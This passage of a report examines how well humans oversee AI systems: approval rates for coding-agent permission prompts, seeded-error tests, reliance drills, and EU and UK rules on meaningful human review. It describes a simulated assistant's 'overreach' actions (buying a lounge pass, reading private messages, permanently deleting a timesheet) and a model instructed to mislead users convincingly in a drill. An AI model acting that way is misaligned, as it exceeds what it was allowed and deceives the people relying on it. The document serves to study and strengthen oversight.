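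The gap arises partly because one rate is per plan and the other is per prompt, and one plan covers many actions. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would have about a 39% chance of refusing at least one of 16 prompts. If a typical plan led to 16 prompts, users would be about as likely to object to something during the work as to the plan beforehand.

Users may also have better grounds for rejecting plans. They can compare a plan with what they had in mind, and rejecting it may only mean that they want part of it changed. Commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. It attributed 31 to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

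Users who overrode 3% of requests could have caught every bad one only if no more than 3% were bad. If 10% were bad, users approved at least 70% of the bad ones. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands, but it doesn't estimate how many requests users should have refused.

The 97% also excludes actions that users had already permitted. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Standing permissions can raise the override rate without changing which actions the user blocks. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions and the user refuses 30, or 3%. If the user grants standing permission for 700 harmless actions, the same 30 refusals become 10% of the remaining 300 prompts.

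In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. The override rate may have fallen from 7% to 3% because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, because users paid less attention or because different people were using it. Prompts asking users to approve actions have since become less common. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of the agent start in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

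### One dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being studied. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

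The command was a seeded error, one inserted on purpose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With more than a thousand testers, chance alone could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the same people refused ordinary prompts, so the figure doesn't show whether they could recognize danger. They had some ability to do so if they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as users of the product do, but none if they refused 13.6% of ordinary prompts too.

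Habituation probably explains some of the drop from 17% to 5%, but how much is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have differed from the others, for example by clicking through faster. Suppose careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands and careless ones catch 4%, however many prompts they have seen. An even mixture would catch 17%. If 96% of the testers who got past 50 prompts were careless, that group would catch 5%, although nobody had become less attentive. Such extreme sorting seems unlikely, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

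The testers also had less to lose than a developer, who may lose weeks of work by approving a destructive command. They worked in a temporary environment and may have wanted to finish quickly, so they may have noticed a dangerous command and approved it anyway. But people who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual, in which case the result would overstate how careful people usually are.

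Anthropic published the test to justify making its own automated check the default instead of human approval, and it chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. Someone without a product to promote therefore needs to repeat the test, preferably with developers working on their own code. Still, the 13.6% catch rate is so low that correcting moderate flaws in the design would not make it good.

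### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

People refused far more in an experiment the same month. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were "overreach" actions that went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

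One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreach requests (40.3%), so their catch rate was 59.7%. They also completed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so their false override rate was 5.9%. They overrode 27% of all requests. Overreach made up 39% of requests but 87% of overrides, so their precision was 2.2 times what chance would have given. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

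The true catch rate may be higher, because people sometimes welcome overreach. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many of them probably thought the call was a good idea, in which case approving it was not a mistake. Excluding that action, participants refused 68% of overreach requests.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's approval group |
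|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Setting | A coding study | Supervising an assistant |
| Bad request | A dangerous command | A plain sentence describing the action |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Bad requests per person | 1 | 7 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.7% |

The number of prompts can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. For a second group in Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. They still approved slightly more of the overreach (46.1%) than people who saw all 18 prompts. Within this narrow range, showing people fewer prompts, with a higher share for overreach, did not make them refuse more.

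The wording and the task probably both mattered. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" describes the consequence, which a reader may have to work out from a command. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, whereas a tester in a coding study may see each prompt as an interruption. In the flight simulation described earlier, people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

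Before the simulated day began, Yan's participants also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, including whether it should read private messages or delete an old record that nobody had asked it to touch. Those questions may have given them an advantage by alerting them to the actions they would later judge. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

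A third group set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules and "go ahead" for ten. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw. This can't be compared directly with the approval group's 40.3%, because people who chose "never" or "go ahead" saw no prompts for that kind of action. But it does show that people who choose to be asked don't necessarily refuse. Participants in this group even approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

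### Why practitioners approve

After their 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Some of their reasons for approving are consistent with calibrated reliance. More than 80% were more willing to approve when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when the request had a clear limit, and nearly all were more comfortable letting it read than write. Interviewees also approved requests that fitted the task they had given the agent. Even if they approve within a second, these people are using information about how likely an action is to be wrong and how much harm it could do.

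People also approve requests for reasons unrelated to the request itself. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar prompts. Another complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster, and a third described skipping review altogether with three hours left to deliver. In a log, these approvals look the same as sensible ones. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference and starts granting permission on the user's behalf.

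Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't seem to be more careful about approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not significant.

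Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some kind of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

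### Interruptions and experience

Users who have stopped reviewing individual actions can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

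Anthropic thinks this happens because users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned which moments need attention.

The same figures would appear if experienced users reviewed less and had more errors to correct. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. It also notes that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The data covered only users who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

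The move to automatic approval could itself raise the interruption rate, because users can stop an agent that never asks for approval only by interrupting it. For this to explain the whole increase, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions manually and 21% when they don't, assuming turns divide between the two kinds of session in the same proportions as sessions do. A difference that large seems implausible, so the users or their tasks probably changed as well.

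Many interruptions aren't corrections. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users gave missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. Even the 32% may overstate the number of errors, because some of those users may only have added information that the agent could not have had. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) doesn't classify such messages as pushback.

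Interruptions also become rarer when agents make fewer mistakes. *Wink* (2026) describes a live trial of a system that corrects a coding agent's misbehavior while the agent is working. Engineers whose agents had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session than those in the comparison group.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that watching does not make up for weaker approval. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. In the whole sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interrupting may be a good way to keep an agent on course, but it can come too late to stop the agent from deleting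 a file.

An invented example shows what would separate the two readings. A new user and two experienced users each supervise 100 turns.

| | New user | Experienced, better supervision | Experienced, more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a serious error | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Interrupted turns with an error | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Interrupted turns without an error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interruption rate | 5% | 9% | 9% |
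| Catch rate | 38% | 88% | 35% |
| Errors not interrupted | 5 | 1 | 13 |

Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but one misses 1 error and the other misses 13. Telling them apart would require checking a sample of uninterrupted turns. It would also help to follow the same users over time on tasks of similar difficulty, and to measure detection delay, because better-targeted supervision should stop errors sooner after they begin.

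A study of interruptions should also count corrections made after the agent finishes, since these are far more common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions with Anthropic's agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A user who learned to interrupt early instead of complaining afterwards would have a higher interruption rate without objecting more often.

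Baumann and colleagues also checked the code that developers kept. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent had written nearly all of the code or only some of it. But an automated scan found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.15 when the developer and the agent had shared the writing. Users seem to have let through about three times as many security flaws per line while objecting just as often, though the projects may have differed in other ways and the scan can make mistakes.

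## How should an organisation monitor overrides?

An organisation that relies on people to check an AI's recommendations needs to know whether they catch its errors, and it may also have to show a regulator that their involvement is genuine. A count of overrides can't establish either, because it doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override any output and stop the system. The design must also allow overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such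 as their faces, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

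Article 14 doesn't mention override rates or review times, although SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* lists tracking override rates, "with alerts for low intervention", as a requirement of the Article.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts a different set of decisions, those that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that EU regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so the rule still covers a decision if the reviewer approves every score without thinking. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) mentions similar advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Here "routinely" describes how people review cases, and someone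 who studies every file may still agree with nearly all the recommendations.

Breaking the rule can lead to a large fine. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews. The Dutch regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case didn't test how often a human reviewer would have to disagree with the software for decisions not to count as fully automated. Uber has appealed.

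In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should consider the relevant information, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did. The draft does not set an override rate or a minimum review time.

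In August, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) said that the ICO's final guidance on AI and automated decisions was due that summer and that a statutory code would probably not take effect until 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

Dutch guidance from July 2025 comes closer to requiring measurement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override decisions and ongoing monitoring through metrics. Override rates are an obvious metric to use for this monitoring.

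### Warning signs in the log

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that organisations should measure how well people oversee AI agents. They suggest looking for several changes:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often as time passes or as its work becomes more complex.
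- The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Any of these signs could mean the reviewer is paying less attention, but practice or a better agent could also explain some of them. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test how often the signs would raise a false alarm. They cite Ancker and colleagues' study of clinic reminders as evidence that fatigue affects acceptance, but that study didn't measure how tired the clinicians were.

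Seeded errors, which the paper calls "canaries", can help separate these explanations. If reviews take half as long as before but reviewers catch the same share of equally difficult canaries, they have probably become more efficient. If they catch a smaller share, they are probably reading less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

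They also warn that poor reviewing can make an AI worse. Developers may use approvals as training data, and tired reviewers may approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would reward style over accuracy. An organisation that shares its logs with a developer should remove the planted errors first, since any that a reviewer approved could be used in training as examples of good answers.

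### The reliance drill

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a more formal version of this test, the "reliance drill", in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An organisation secretly impairs an AI's output and checks whether users notice, much as companies send fake scam emails to test their staff. As a demonstration, the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to mislead the user convincingly. When asked which heart disorder is associated with a particular heart sound, the model chose aortic stenosis instead of the correct answer, atrial septal defect, which it usually gave without the instruction.

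To run a drill, the organisation first decides what kind of mistake to introduce and assesses the risk. It then carries out the drill, repairs any harm, and helps users who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. In a hypothetical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one email in a thousand contains a small medical error. The software prevents doctors from sending emails during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when something is urgent.

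Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance more narrowly than usual, as following advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses a planted error because they don't know the right treatment isn't over-relying on the AI in this sense. That doctor needs medical training, and a warning to be more sceptical of the AI would help little. An organisation could distinguish over-reliance from a lack of medical knowledge by giving similar doctors the same case without the AI's advice.

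The proposed pass mark is too strict for a drill with several errors, because a user has to report every one. Someone who catches 80% of errors would have a 33% chance of catching all five in a five-error drill. The pass mark is also too lenient, because someone who rejects every output would pass. A better drill would include correct outputs and count how many of those the user rejects.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but don't report running it. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions alone, with an AI, or with an AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance, and whether they make students so suspicious that their overall scores fall.

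### A monitoring procedure

These ideas can be combined into a procedure that also measures needless overrides:

1. Log the recommendation, the AI's version, any decision the person made before seeing the advice, the final decision, the time of each step and the person's reason.
2. Take random samples of both accepted and overridden recommendations, and ask experts to judge them blind.
3. Insert seeded errors at random moments and record how many people catch.
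4. Compare the results by workload, time of day and case difficulty.
5. Investigate any drop in the catch rate or rise in the false override rate, and measure again after making changes.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, also recommends part of the first step. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Asking for a first decision in every case would take time and could change how people use the advice, so an organisation might ask only in a random subset of cases.

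The organisation should also ask people to explain some of their acceptances. If only overrides require an explanation, accepting becomes the easier choice. The reasons people give may still be unreliable, as they were when the Birmingham doctors picked whichever default the software offered.

In the second step, the experts should see what the person knew at the time, but not the recommendation or the person's decision, since either could influence their judgement. Two experts should independently judge at least some of the cases, to show how often experts disagree.

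The organisation needs both samples and must weight each by the number of cases it represents. Suppose people overrode 500 of 10,000 recommendations in a month.

| | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 500 | 9,500 |
| Recommendations reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Found to be wrong | 120 | 6 |
| Estimated number wrong in the whole month | 300 | 285 |

The estimated catch rate is 300 ÷ (300 + 285), or 51%. Without the weighting, it would be 120 ÷ (120 + 6), or 95%, which would wrongly suggest that people were missing almost no errors.

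Even the correct estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on six errors among the accepted cases. The true share of accepted recommendations that were wrong could plausibly be from 1.4% to 6.4%, which would put the catch rate between about 33% and 70%. Reviewing more accepted cases would narrow the range, but experts would spend most of their time on correct recommendations. Seeding errors is more efficient because the organisation already knows those recommendations are wrong.

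### How many seeded errors?

The number depends on the expected catch rate, *p*, and the margin of error, *E*. For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

An organisation needs 62 seeded errors to measure a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 61.5, rounded up). If people caught 50 of the 62, the estimate would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 90%.

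| Expected catch rate | Seeded errors needed for ±10 points | Seeded errors needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many seeded errors. The formula assumes the results are independent. If three reviewers handled all 62 errors, the figure might be a poor guide to the rest of the staff.

Comparing two catch rates requires more seeded errors than estimating one. With 62 seeded errors in quiet periods and 62 in busy ones, the difference between two catch rates near 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the organisation would need about 290 seeded errors in each kind of period. Dividing workload, time of day and difficulty into three levels each would create 27 combinations and require 1,674 seeded errors,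 at 62 per combination. It is therefore better to choose one or two important comparisons in advance.

The software should show the errors at random times. If most of the difficult ones happened to appear in the afternoon, people might seem to become less careful after lunch. Experts should also rate the difficulty of each error before the software shows it to users, because an error that many people miss will look difficult in hindsight.

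At the rate Hunter and colleagues suggest, one seeded error per thousand emails, it would take about 62,000 emails to produce 62 errors. A doctor who sent 50 emails a day would need more than five working years to see that many errors. A group of 62 such doctors would need about 20 working days, with each seeing one error on average. That could measure the group's catch rate, but would give almost no information about any individual doctor.

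### Risks of seeding errors

At worst, a seeded error harms someone. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode only in test environments, because deliberate mistakes in a live system could cause real ones. For example, the software might propose an unsuitable insulin dose, which the doctor would have to mark as wrong and correct. Hunter and colleagues would allow some live drills, but where the danger is too great, as in nuclear command and control, they would restrict drills to training exercises.

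Live tests are more realistic, but some organisations can get much of that realism without the danger. An insurer could put a closed claim back in the queue with an altered recommendation, since no decision on it would take effect. With an AI agent, the software could change only the text of a permission request, as Anthropic did in its study of 1,053 testers. In a real case, the software should block any action based on the seeded error, then immediately show the person the genuine recommendation. This would still cause a delay, so it would not suit emergencies.

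Seeding also changes how often people encounter errors. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, seeding errors into another 2% of cases doubles the number of mistakes. People may become more suspicious, which would make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in normal work. Seeding one case in a thousand would add only about 5% to the number of mistakes, but collecting enough data would take much longer.

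The seeded errors also need to resemble the AI's real ones. Errors from past cases are a good source, while errors that another AI invents may be unusually obvious or subtle. A high catch rate for absurd drug doses would not show that doctors notice plausible but wrong diagnoses. If blind review finds a much lower catch rate for real errors than for seeded ones, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

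Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose of each drill afterwards. It also seems fair to tell staff in advance that seeded errors exist, without saying when they will appear.

### Should there be a target override rate?

Some people argue that a very low override rate shows that reviewers are rubber-stamping. The unsigned web guide *Article 22 automated decisions* argues that a firm whose reviewers approve 99.8% of recommendations is effectively running an automated process. It adds that the ICO and the courts consider human involvement meaningful only if reviewers sometimes override the system. The ICO's draft guidance doesn't include this condition. It requires reviewers to have the ability and authority to change a decision,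 and they could have both but rarely need to use them.

The argument has some merit when the system makes many mistakes. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override 0.2% of its recommendations, they miss at least 96% of its errors. But if it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, an override rate of 0.2% is twice that of a perfect reviewer.

A minimum quota for overrides can make decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 two-option cases. A careful reviewer catches eight of its ten errors and makes no needless overrides, so 998 final decisions are right. If the employer requires an override rate of 5%, the reviewer has to override another 42 recommendations. The easiest way to do so is to reject correct ones, which would reduce the number of right decisions to 956.

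If an organisation sets a minimum override rate and counts small edits as overrides, reviewers could meet it by making trivial changes, such as slightly adjusting a recommended dose. These would do less damage than larger changes, but the override rate would look healthy even if reviewers had stopped checking anything important. A maximum rate would discourage people from correcting real errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

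An override rate is useful as a trigger for investigation. If audits show that an AI is wrong 4% of the time and the organisation wants people to catch at least 80% of its errors, people must override at least 3.2% of its recommendations. A rate clearly below 3.2% shows that they are missing the goal, but a higher rate doesn't show that they are meeting it.

A target for the catch rate on seeded errors would be better than an override quota, but people could manipulate it too. They might learn to recognise the seeded errors, warn colleagues about them or reject anything slightly unusual. The organisation should keep changing the errors and report the false override rate alongside the catch rate.

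### Surveillance

A log that records every decision and its timing also shows how fast each employee works. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. This could also make the data less reliable, because an employee who knows that short reviews look bad can leave each case open for another minute without reading it.

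An employer could reduce the problem by reporting results for teams, keeping them out of decisions about pay and deleting individual records after a fixed period. Individual catch rates would usually be too imprecise to justify discipline. But with team results alone, an employer might miss a reviewer who approves everything. If the employer suspects this from the logs, a longer test in a training environment would be fairer than acting on one or two missed errors.

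Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the AI's work. If a whole team's catch rate drops when its queue doubles, the obvious remedy is to shorten the queue or hire more people, since retraining individuals wouldn't fix the cause.

### When the AI changes

An update can change how often an AI is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes, so results from the old version may not apply to the new one. AESIA advises paying special attention when introducing a new version of the model or its data. Before switching, an organisation can run both versions on the same past cases and ask experts to review those where the recommendations differ. Their review shows whether the new version is more accurate and provides realistic errors for later tests.

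An organisation can reuse some seeded errors after an update to the AI, showing each one to different people than before, to help show whether reviewers have become more or less careful. It also needs new errors that reflect the new version's weaknesses. Changes to the screen layout, the types of case or an agent's standing permissions can also make old override rates useless for comparison, even if the AI stays the same.

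Frequent updates may leave too little time to measure a catch rate for each version. For example, a team that needs three months to collect 62 results will never have a reliable rate if the vendor releases a new version every month. The team could seed more errors, pool its results with those of other teams using the same version, or ask the vendor to update less often.
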